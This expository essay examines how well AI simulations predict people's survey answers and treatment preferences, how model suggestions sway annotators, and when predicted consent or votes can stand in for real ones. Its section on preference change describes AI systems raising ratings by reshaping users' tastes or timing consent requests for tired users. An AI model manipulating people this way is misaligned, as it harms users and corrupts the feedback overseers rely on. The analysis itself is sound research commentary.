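The 500 answers didn't make the twins significantly more accurate than the 14 demographic facts did. They improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving because the twins' answers can be in the right order but still be wrong. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4. If their twins answer 3 and 3, each is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but the person with the higher answer now has the twin with the higher answer.

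Twins can exceed the correlation of 0.20 on some measures. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, when the model had only the interview, the correlation across people was 0.56 for personality traits and 0.11 for the money games, in which participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't reveal how participants would play, and none of the simulations predicted their choices more closely than the sample's average did. The participants weren't very consistent in the games, with a correlation of 0.44 between their own choices two weeks apart.

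Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel that has surveyed the same households for years. In one test, they gave GPT-5.4 the background and pre-2023 answers of 500 people and had it predict their 2023 answers. It matched 53% of the answers, compared with 48% without any information about the person. It did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on subjective questions and unusual people. A prediction is least likely to replace an answer for those subjective questions and unusual people, because the most common response is a poor guide.

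### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A simulation can describe a group accurately and still be wrong about many of its members. Suppose 60 of 100 diners like the fish. A program that picks 60 diners at random and labels them as liking it gets the total exactly right, but on average it labels only 52 of the 100 diners correctly (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

Jia and colleagues found that information about individuals improved predictions of group results much more than predictions of individual answers. The distance between GPT-5.4's answer distributions and the real ones fell from 0.53 to 0.31, where 0 means identical, while individual accuracy rose by only five points. The personas also mostly failed to reproduce which respondents resembled each other across many questions. A company that used them to divide its customers into types could therefore get the wrong types even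 if the average looked plausible.

Predicting a distribution of answers may not require individual records. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system trained without interviews or individual answers. On new survey questions, about 4.7% of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was given a few examples.

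An old survey can be even better at predicting a group's answers. By the same measure, Park and colleagues found that the published 2022 General Social Survey was about 7% away from their participants' answer distributions, while their best simulations were about 11% away. But the most common answers from 2022 matched only 56% of individual participants' answers, compared with 72% for the simulations. Someone who wants to know how a country divides on a question from an old survey can look it up, but the simulations are more useful for guessing a particular person's answer.

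Group averages are less reliable for new questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the twins' average differed from the real one by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues estimate is about as accurate as the average of ten real people's answers. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published their report, sells surveys of real people, while three of the researchers behind the interview simulations later founded a company that sells simulations.

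### Would a more capable model close the gap?

Better models have so far helped only a little. Claude Opus 5.5 matched about four percentage points more of the survey answers than GPT-4o when both had the same information, while giving Opus 5.5 the interview instead of demographic facts added nine points. The four-point gain may overstate how much more accurately Opus 5.5 modeled people, because GPT-4o's answers varied more from one run to the next. Once Park and colleagues corrected for such inconsistency, they found no difference between the two models on the survey. Peng and colleagues got their best overall results with GPT-4.1, although they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Jia and colleagues found only small differences between models from three companies.

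One obstacle is *missing information*. Suppose two diners have identical records, but one likes anchovies and the other doesn't. Any model that sees only the records will predict the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one. A more capable model can draw better conclusions from what a person said in an interview, but it can't recover what they never mentioned. More data can help. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, along with their interviews and surveys. It matched 75.2% of the answers, compared with 72.8% for Opus 5.5 and 79.5% for the participants' own retest. But training it required hundreds of people to answer the same questions it was supposed to predict.

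The person may also *not have formed an answer yet*. A model might predict what she will choose when shown a particular wording, but she may not already hold that opinion. The prediction can look more definite than the opinion is. Opus 5.5 gave almost the same answers when Park and colleagues ran a simulation twice, whereas real participants changed about a fifth of theirs within two weeks. A developer who saw only the simulation couldn't tell that the person was undecided. Asking her might lead her to think about the question for the first time.

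*Preferences that change* cause a different problem, because even a complete record can become outdated. The interview study didn't test this, since participants answered the survey right after the interview. The Dutch study predicted later answers from earlier ones, but a mismatch could mean that someone changed her mind or that she always answered that question inconsistently. A capable model could learn how opinions usually change after people have children or lose a job. It would still have to find out that a particular person had lost her job, and people react differently to the same event.

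*Options nobody has encountered* give the model no reactions to learn from. People often stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call a default effect. The digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the base model had learned the classic result from its training text. A more capable model, with a better general account of what people like, might predict reactions to a new dish, but nobody could confirm the predictions until some people had tasted it.

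Greater capability can also make a model worse at imitating people. A model that predicts people well must reproduce their ignorance too, but the twins tended to know facts that their human counterparts didn't, and to make more rational choices. Giving Opus 5.5 more information about each person did not make its choices in the money games less calculating.

More capable models will probably narrow the gap, especially if people let them use more detailed records. A prediction may then be good enough for trying out a questionnaire or choosing a restaurant for a friend. But researchers know how accurate the simulations are only because real people answered the same questions, and they will have to keep surveying some people to detect when accuracy falls. Pew Research Center, which conducts opinion polls, accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers but insists that the point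 of polling is to ask real people for their views. This objection would hold even if simulations were usually right, because only asking people gives them a chance to say something nobody predicted.

### When annotators see the model's answer

Developers often show annotators a model's label and ask them to check it. This is a useful way to save money only if the annotators work faster and still judge for themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators. Most of them read short passages from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, and marked which of 20 themes applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labeled each of 200 passages, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

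Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, as a list or already highlighted on the screen. The majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked when working without suggestions, and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the display. In one version the list was labeled as coming from AI, and people still accepted most of it.

Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels as an answer key for GPT-4. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, but its F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its list. A developer with only the second answer key would have concluded that the model was much better at the task than the first key indicated.

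The suggestions could also have changed what researchers learned about the speakers. Unaided annotators found four passages in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which would make data look like a common reason for those decisions.

Twenty themes are a lot to keep in mind, so the list may have reminded annotators of some they had overlooked, and some of the added labels may have been improvements. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and agreed with each other more, but this isn't evidence of better labels, because both would also happen if they had simply copied the same list. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they weren't all clicking without reading. They also didn't work any faster. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer model's suggestions could be harder to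 resist because they are more often plausible.

### Systems that change what people want

Annotators who accept a suggested theme may not have changed any opinion that matters to them. Conversation with an AI system can have larger effects. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is harder to dismiss than a survey answer, which someone might give to please the researcher.

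Persuasion isn't always harmful, since a donor may have learned something true about the charity. But it means a developer can raise a system's approval ratings either by making the system better at giving people what they already want or by having it change their preferences to match its output.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues put this problem into mathematical form. Developers usually assume that a person's ratings follow a fixed rule R, and train a system to choose actions a that maximize the total rating. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's current preferences θ, which the system's actions can change:

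total rating = sum of R(aₜ, θₜ), where θₜ₊₁ depends on aₜ and θₜ

Suppose a meal service cooks ten dinners for a diner and wants the highest total rating. At first she would rate fish 8 and burgers 6. After two burgers she develops a taste for them, and would then rate burgers 9 and fish 5. Ten fish dinners would earn 80 points and ten burgers 6 + 6 + 8 × 9, or 84, so the service cooks burgers. Under her original preferences, ten burgers are worth 60 points and ten fish dinners 80, while under her new ones they are worth 90 and 50. Each of her ratings is sincere and correct when she gives it.

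Judging the service by her original preferences would prevent it from making her like burgers for its own benefit, but it would also count against a cooking course that taught her to enjoy food she used to dislike. Judging it by her later preferences rewards it for changing them. The service could avoid any change that either her earlier or later self would reject, but then it might cook almost nothing new. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success when preferences can change, and found that each either allowed influence that people may not want or was too cautious.

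A shorter planning horizon helps in this example. A service that maximizes only tonight's rating cooks fish, which she rates 8, instead of a burger, which she rates 6, so it never serves the two burgers that would change her taste. Carroll and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy. It doesn't help when influence raises ratings immediately, as when a chatbot can talk her into a higher rating within a single conversation. A service with a short horizon might also change her taste by accident.

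*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument about people who adapt to a system after its release. Developers train the system on data from before the release, as if its behavior would leave the world unchanged. Once people respond to it, both their behavior and the ratings used to judge the system can change. This may make the system look worse, for example when an election forecast leads more of the trailing candidate's supporters to vote. It can also make the system look better. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who train on AI annotations, then confirm the AI's suggestions, which become the labels for its next version. The paper reports no experiment and doesn't estimate how quickly this would happen.

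### Why the answer has to be independent

In the radiology example, later diagnoses could still expose the problem, because the AI's influence on radiologists doesn't change whether a patient has cancer. If the AI misses a certain kind of tumor and radiologists learn to miss it too, their labels will agree with the AI, but some of the patients they cleared will turn out to have cancer.

There is no such check for the diner's new taste for burgers. She likes them now, so her ratings are accurate, and the service will get excellent results when tested against her current preferences. Researchers could compare her with similar people who didn't use the service, which would show that her taste had changed but not which taste the service should cater to. She could also say whether she minds how her taste changed, but the service may have influenced that opinion too.

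Developers therefore need to collect some answers before the system can affect them. They can record an annotator's own label before showing the model's suggestion as a second opinion. To detect influence over a longer period, they could give a random group of users a version of the system that doesn't adapt to their ratings. Comparing this group with other users would show whether the adaptive version was changing what people like. Such comparisons become harder once nearly everyone talks to similar chatbots, because no unaffected group is left. Answers recorded earlier would then be valuable, even though some would be out of date.

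People can be given relevant facts and still answer independently. The diner can't give a considered answer about the cashew sauce unless somebody tells her about the nuts, and annotators are better at judging two recipes if they know which energy figure is wrong. This information also influences the answer, but the diner can check it, and it would be just as relevant if it led her to refuse. The risk to independence is greater when the system being evaluated chooses which facts she sees, so a developer should have someone else choose or verify them.

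The answers also have to come from people. Pew Research Center describes how someone could set up five AI accounts on a website that pays $1 per survey, have each account complete 200 surveys a day and earn $30,000 a month. Pew selects the members of its own panel and sends each of them fewer than two surveys a month, so a member who cheated with AI would make about $22.

Filling in predicted answers for people's convenience can change the answers they give. Suppose a survey company shows a diner its prediction of each answer and lets her correct any that are wrong. If she leaves 95% of them unchanged, the company may believe that its model is 95% accurate and that it can stop asking her. To check, it would have to ask her some of the questions without showing its predictions.

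## Consent and voting: when a correct prediction is not enough

A survey company that predicts people's answers instead of asking them will get some answers wrong. Suppose a hospital does the same with consent, and operates on 1,000 conscious patients because a model predicts that they would agree. If the model is right about 950 of them, the hospital has wronged the 50 who would have refused, but it has also operated on the other 950 without permission.

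### What makes consent valid

A doctor can generally treat an adult only if the patient is able to decide, knows what the treatment involves, is free to refuse and indicates that she agrees. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a decision if a disorder of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate her choice. An unwise choice alone doesn't show that she lacks capacity.

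The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets similar conditions for organizations that rely on consent to use personal data. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", which the person gives "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains these elements in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

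| Element | Example in medicine | Example in data protection | Who can establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The patient can weigh the risks | The user is old enough to consent | Others can assess it |
| Information | She knows the main risks and alternatives | She knows what the company will do with her data | Others can assess it |
| Freedom | Nobody pressures her | She can refuse without a penalty | Others can assess it |
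| Specificity | She agrees to this operation | She agrees to this use of her data | Others can assess it |
| Indication | She says yes or signs | She ticks an empty box | Only she can give it; others can record it |

Other people can sometimes assess the first four elements better than the person herself. A patient may believe she understands the risks when she doesn't, and a doctor can find this out by asking her to explain them. A more capable model might detect the misunderstanding sooner. Outsiders can also investigate whether someone was free to refuse. The EDPB doubts that most employees can refuse an employer's request for their data without fearing the consequences. But it accepts their consent to appear in the background of a film if those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere during the filming. An inspector could check whether the desks were equivalent without knowing what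 any employee wanted.

Under the GDPR, consent must be the person's own act, and Article 7 requires the company to be able to demonstrate that she gave it. *Orange Romania*, a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a telephone company that kept copies of customers' identity documents. The Court held that a contract clause stating that the customer consented doesn't prove consent if the company ticked the box before the customer signed. The judgment quotes Recital 32 of the GDPR, under which silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent. A company's prediction that a customer would have ticked the box herself doesn't count as her consent, however accurate it is.

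### When the patient cannot answer

A patient in a coma can't consent to treatment. She may have written an *advance directive*, which records her wishes in case she loses capacity. But according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), most people don't write one, and directives often don't cover the decision doctors face. In many countries a relative then decides as the patient's *surrogate*, under the principle of *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that this principle combines a question about what the patient would have decided with the moral claim that the surrogate should choose the same. The surrogate's judgment about what the patient would have decided is a fact-estimating label, because it doesn't change what she would have decided.

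Researchers test surrogates on hypothetical cases. For example, they ask a patient to imagine that a stroke has left her in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake up. She says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know.

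Surrogates may make some of these errors even when they understand the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that differences in people's attitudes to risk explain part of the inaccuracy, and finds that surrogates can't entirely put their own wishes aside.

The review doesn't support the stronger claim, in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, while guessing at random between treatment and no treatment would be right half the time. But they may be no better than a simple rule. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, predicted that every patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember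 and communicate, and that no patient would want it otherwise. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule used no information about the individual patient, so the surrogates' knowledge of the patient gave them no measurable advantage.

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the *patient preference predictor* in 2014. In their proposal, as described in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preference from the answers of similar people.

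*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested such a system on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used demographic facts, another used data that hospital records are likely to contain, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation more accurately than that person's partner did, and the most accurate reached 70.6%.

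These people might have answered the survey differently if they had known more. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, studied 1,469 older adults from the same Swiss survey program. Those who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A doctor asking for their consent would have to tell them the real odds first. A model trained on their survey answers would learn to predict what they want while they are misinformed, and improving its accuracy wouldn't correct this.

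In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a different predictor, a language model trained on the individual patient's own data, such as emails, interviews and health records. When they replied to critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they had not completed a detailed prototype. They cite the 85% accuracy of the interview simulations of a thousand Americans as evidence that one is feasible, but 85% is the normalized figure, not the share of answers the simulations got right.

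In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, which they generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of these choices, GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of the other 20 correctly. Given only five, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A newer model might need fewer examples, but tests on synthetic patients can't show how well any model would predict a real person's choices.

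### Why the case is stronger when nobody can ask

Earp and colleagues want relatives and doctors to use a predictor as one source of information. For example, it might find an email that John wrote in 1990, after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he would never want to live if he couldn't communicate. His family could then judge how much weight to give the email. A prediction might relieve relatives of some of the burden of deciding, and it would give doctors some guidance when a patient has no relatives.

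Critics object that predictors threaten patients' autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with her race, age or income. A personalized predictor partly answers this objection, but only if the patient's data represents her well. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often omit the preferences of marginalized patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A model can't infer from a missing order whether a patient wants resuscitation or never trusted the hospital enough to discuss it.

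Even if a predictor is perfect, a patient who would agree to treatment hasn't agreed to it. If she is awake, this objection is decisive, and asking her gives the doctor better evidence as well as permission. If she is in a coma, nobody can obtain her consent, and the same objection applies to her husband's guess and to the doctor's. Somebody still has to decide, because withholding treatment is a decision too. The only choice is then between predictions, so a prediction's accuracy is a good reason to use it, but the authority to act on it comes from the law or the surrogate. If she is only sedated and the decision can wait until tomorrow, the doctors should wait and ask her.

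A prediction of what a particular patient would want is hard to check, because she may die before anyone can ask her, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. Researchers can compare predictors on hypothetical cases, as they do with surrogates, but patients' answers may not last. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways, so a model could correctly predict what a patient said two years ago and still be wrong about what she would say now.

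Patients may also care who makes a decision, regardless of what is decided. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred their surrogates to decide for them. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 90%, and excluding one study that reported 2% raises it to 71%. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, members of patient advisory councils rejected letting AI make treatment decisions on its own, with an average rating of 1.38 out of 5. But only 21 people took part, nearly all white and most with a university degree.

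While people are well, doctors can ask how they want treatment decisions made if they can no longer make them. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that an advance directive could let a person choose between a surrogate and a predictor. If she chose the predictor, her choice would give its later predictions authority. Earp and colleagues also discuss a proposal in which the predictor fills in a draft directive for her to correct and approve. Her approval would turn its guesses into her own instructions. But people tend to accept suggestions, so it would be better to ask her the most important questions before showing her the draft.

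### What silence does in organ donation

Since 2020, English law has treated most adults as having agreed to donate their organs after death unless they recorded a refusal or appointed someone else to decide. This seems to contradict the idea that consent requires an act, because a person can become a donor without ever thinking about it.

Silence can be an act. If the chair of a committee asks whether anyone objects to moving the next meeting to Tuesday, the members who say nothing have agreed. They heard the question, knew what their silence would mean and could easily have objected. Someone who reads about the donation law and deliberately does nothing is in much the same position. But someone who has never heard of the law hasn't done anything that could count as agreeing. In her case the permission comes from Parliament, which gave her a veto she didn't know about.

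One can still defend the law as a prediction about people who left no record. Suppose 70 of 100 such people would have agreed to donate. Presuming agreement would be wrong for 30 of them, and presuming refusal would be wrong for 70. Presuming agreement is then better unless taking organs from an unwilling person is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as bad as losing the organs of a willing one. English law partly treats the presumption as an estimate, because a close relative can overturn it with convincing evidence that the dead person would not have consented.

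Under such a law, silence is only weak evidence of what any individual wants. In an online experiment reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. When they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. Presuming agreement came close to what people chose when they had to answer, but many of them would have looked unwilling under the opt-in rule.

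The argument from prediction is weaker here than for an unforeseen coma, because the government had decades to ask. It could require an answer from everyone who applies for a driving license, for example, and keep the presumption for people who never replied. Data protection law doesn't need such a presumption, since a company that gets no answer can just not use the data.

### A perfectly predicted election

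Elections take time and money, but Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that announcing an AI's predicted winner would not replace an election, even if the AI could predict the result with certainty. They use this as an analogy in an argument about who should choose research questions. Their opponent asks why an AI that understood human values perfectly shouldn't choose them. Heidari and Mohseni grant that such an AI is possible, but reply that values are not fixed facts to be discovered. In their view, people settle what matters to them partly by deliberating, and the result has authority because they deliberated and voted.

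Suppose a model predicts that Rivera will win a city's election for mayor with 52% of the vote, and the city cancels the election and appoints her. The residents have a mayor nobody voted for. They also had no campaign in which to question her, although the model presumably accounted for the effects a campaign would have had. In a real city, the losing side also couldn't demand a recount and would have to trust whoever runs the model.

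One reply is that people care more about outcomes than about procedure. There is good evidence that this is true of their willingness to accept decisions. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, reports many experiments on whether people accept decisions by public authorities. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the outcome mattered far more.

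This doesn't show that a prediction could give Rivera the right to govern. People often accept a welcome decision without asking who was entitled to make it. 48% of the residents in the example will dislike the outcome whether or not the city holds the election, so they need some other reason to accept her as mayor. Trivedi and colleagues argue that decisions lose legitimacy when they bypass public participation, and that people may then resist or withdraw their cooperation. Their paper doesn't measure how strong this effect is.

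The reply is more convincing for minor decisions. If residents don't mind who picks the color of the park benches, a good prediction of what they would like is probably enough. Heidari and Mohseni accept that full deliberation is costly and that people can delegate many routine choices, as long as they set the standards and keep real authority to reject proposals. They also welcome AI systems that summarize the public's preferences and suggest research priorities.

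The physicist César Hidalgo proposed in 2018 that each citizen could have a software agent that learns her views and votes on bills for her. In *Large Language Models as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo trained language models on people's opinions of policies from the programs of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted a person's remaining choices better than assuming she always supports the proposals of the candidate closest to her politics. They also improved estimates of what the whole group wanted when researchers had answers from only a sample. This is evidence that such agents can forecast opinions, but the models cast no real votes in the experiment.

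Agents that vote on citizens' behalf could decide a close vote by making errors. Suppose 520 of 1,000 citizens support a new tram line and 480 oppose it. If the agents mispredict 10% of the citizens on each side, they cast 516 votes in favor (468 + 48), and the proposal still passes. If they mispredict 10% of the supporters but only 5% of the opponents, they cast 492 votes in favor (468 + 24), and it fails, even though the agents are more accurate overall. The agents could make more errors about supporters if supporters had left fewer records of their opinions.

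If a citizen appoints an agent to vote for her, sees how it will vote and can overrule it, she has authorized its votes in roughly the way she authorizes a member of parliament. If the government built the agent from her data without asking her, its vote would only be an estimate of her opinion, like a poll result.

### Standing instructions to AI agents

People already authorize some decisions in advance. Suppose the diner tells an AI agent to order her dinner every Friday, spend no more than $40 and never order anything with nuts. The agent can then act without asking her each week. If it orders a soup she dislikes, it has predicted her taste badly, but it had permission. A $60 meal would exceed her instructions even if the agent correctly predicted that she would love it.

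| | The agent expects her to approve | The agent expects her to object |
|---|---|---|
| Within her instructions | Order | Ask first if there is time |
| Outside her instructions | Ask | Don't order |

The value-of-asking formula is useful for decisions within her instructions, where a question may not be worth the interruption. For a decision outside them, the agent needs to ask her even if it is almost certain of the answer. For example, permission to order dinner doesn't include permission to give the restaurant her medical records in exchange for a discount. The agent also needs to ask again when something has changed that she probably didn't anticipate, for example if she has just told it that her doctor put her on a strict diet.

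She could give much broader instructions, such as "order whatever you think I'd like". The agent's prediction would then be enough, because she has decided it should be. Consent under data protection law has to be narrower. According to JD Supra's *Chapter 8*, a guide to consent under the GDPR, it must be limited to a specific context and can't cover an open-ended set of uses. So an instruction to agree to whatever any website asks would probably not produce valid consent.

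People also need to be able to change their minds. APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, explains that a person can withdraw consent at any time, that withdrawing it should be as simple as giving it, and that earlier use of the data remains lawful. The same rule would suit the Friday dinners. If the diner cancels on Saturday, the agent had permission for Friday's meal but has none for the next one.

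A patient who has lost capacity can't cancel her instructions in this way, so what she authorized beforehand has to be clearer. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), participants discussed an AI agent that would speak for them in medical decisions. Some wanted it to defend wishes they had expressed while lucid, even if their families objected, but they also wanted a relative or clinician to approve what it did. One participant recognized that priorities change with age but still preferred a fixed legal document, because a system that keeps learning might change its interpretation of her wishes.

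### What a yes leaves open

Developers who treat consent as feedback can easily misread it. A person may agree because she is misinformed. Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation* reports a survey in which 80% of people wanted resuscitation. Their estimate of the chance of survival best predicted their answer. One of the researchers thinks many of them would decline if they knew how low that chance is and how often survivors suffer brain damage.

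People may also agree because they expect to lose something by refusing. The European Commission gives the example of an online movie service that asks customers for their sexual orientation or political beliefs. A customer who thinks she has to answer to see the movies isn't consenting freely. Other people agree out of habit. Global Compliance News' *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020) describes "click fatigue", in which people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. If a developer rewarded a system for every click on "accept", the system could learn to ask when people are tired or in a hurry.

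Even free and informed consent shows only that the person permitted something. The EDPB notes that consent doesn't make it fair to collect data that a company doesn't need. A patient who signs a consent form allows a hospital to replace her knee, and she may have had good reasons to sign. To learn whether the operation was a good idea, the hospital has to ask her a year later how much the knee hurts and how far she can walk.

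## Market evidence: which human judgments are paid for

AI developers pay doctors well to correct models' medical answers, while a hospital doesn't usually pay a patient to say how her new knee feels. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, doctors can earn $110 to $250 an hour through Mercor, a San Francisco company that finds professionals for AI developers. Such prices depend on what models get wrong today and on how many people can point it out, so they don't show which human judgments will still matter when models are much more capable.

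### What developers buy

Mercor's experts write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer. The Information describes a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer difficult biology questions that each took about two hours. One question asked which laboratory method would best test thousands of genetic variants for under $50,000. Other professionals write *rubrics*, lists of criteria for scoring a model's answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this work to designing the bar exam for lawyers.

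| What developers collect | Target | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of a factual error | What is true of the disease, law or program | Fact-estimating |
| Hard problem with its answer | The correct answer | Fact-estimating |
| Scoring rubric | Partly facts, partly the standards of a client, company or profession | Fact-estimating, except where the author has the authority to set the standard |
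| Rating of style | How readers or users react | One response among many if the rater belongs to the audience, otherwise an estimate |
| A user's own feedback | Whether the answer satisfied that user | Target-defining, if the user considered it |

Rubrics are the hardest to classify. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work by one of Mercor's competitors, includes a client named Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break, but it didn't warn her that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. A rubric writer might take off a point for this. A better model could work out the deadline from tax law without the writer's help. How serious the omission is depends on what clients want from a tax adviser,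 so here the writer is estimating other people's wishes, as the restaurant chain's hired taster does.

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says that models lack two kinds of professional knowledge: how people do a task and how a particular company wants it done. Brendan Foody runs Mercor and hopes to sell both. A company's own standard defines the target, but the company sets that standard, and Mercor's contractors can only help write it down or apply it.

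### Revenue and pay

Data companies often report *gross revenue*, which is everything their customers pay, including the share that goes to contractors. They also *annualize* it, for example by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12. The figures below come from The Information, estimates by the research firm Sacra, and Inc. Russia, which relays a TechCrunch report.

| Company | Revenue | Source |
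|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million gross in the first half of 2026 | The Information, from company documents |
| Mercor | $3 billion annualized gross at the end of October 2026 | Sacra, estimate |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion annualized gross from AI training, up from $550 million in January | The Information, from two insiders |
| Micro1 | $500 million annualized gross, $150–200 million net | Inc. Russia |
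| Surge AI | $1.2 billion annualized in 2024 | Sacra, estimate |

*Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives Surge AI's 2025 revenue as $1.4 billion. Neither Surge figure is labeled as gross or net.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports from the Mercor documents that contractors receive about two thirds of the company's revenue. Mercor's annualized gross revenue was about $2 billion in June, so contractors would receive about $3.7 million a day. This roughly fits the company's claim, in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which averages about $133 each. At Mercor's advertised average of $111 an hour, that is a little over an hour's work, so for most of them this is probably a side job.

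Foody writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If all of them worked, $4 million a day would come to 80 cents each, so he is probably counting everyone who has signed up. Foody also gave the figure of over 100,000 that Dagens PS reports. Estimates for Surge AI range from about 50,000 contractors (Sacra) to hundreds of thousands (Dagens PS).

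Pay varies a lot by profession. Mercor offers lawyers $60 to $150 an hour and finance experts $60 to $180. According to Mercor's compilation of salary data, AI trainers across the industry earn an average of $31 an hour, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Dagens PS cites a Finnish report about a company that promised people €26 an hour to label data in Swedish, while workers described pay as low as €3.

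### The end of Mechanical Turk

For 21 years, Amazon's Mechanical Turk paid people a few cents at a time for small tasks. The service's notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), announces that it closed permanently on September 30, 2026. The notice explains how workers and customers can collect their money but gives no reason for the closure. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) quotes an earlier banner in which Amazon said only that it had decided to close the service after an assessment.

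TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) points out that AI systems now do some of the simple tasks that the marketplace used to offer. This probably contributed to the shutdown. But even after Amazon had stopped accepting new customers, Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Make money in your spare time* still said that people do many things "much more effectively than computers", such as identifying objects in photographs and transcribing recordings.

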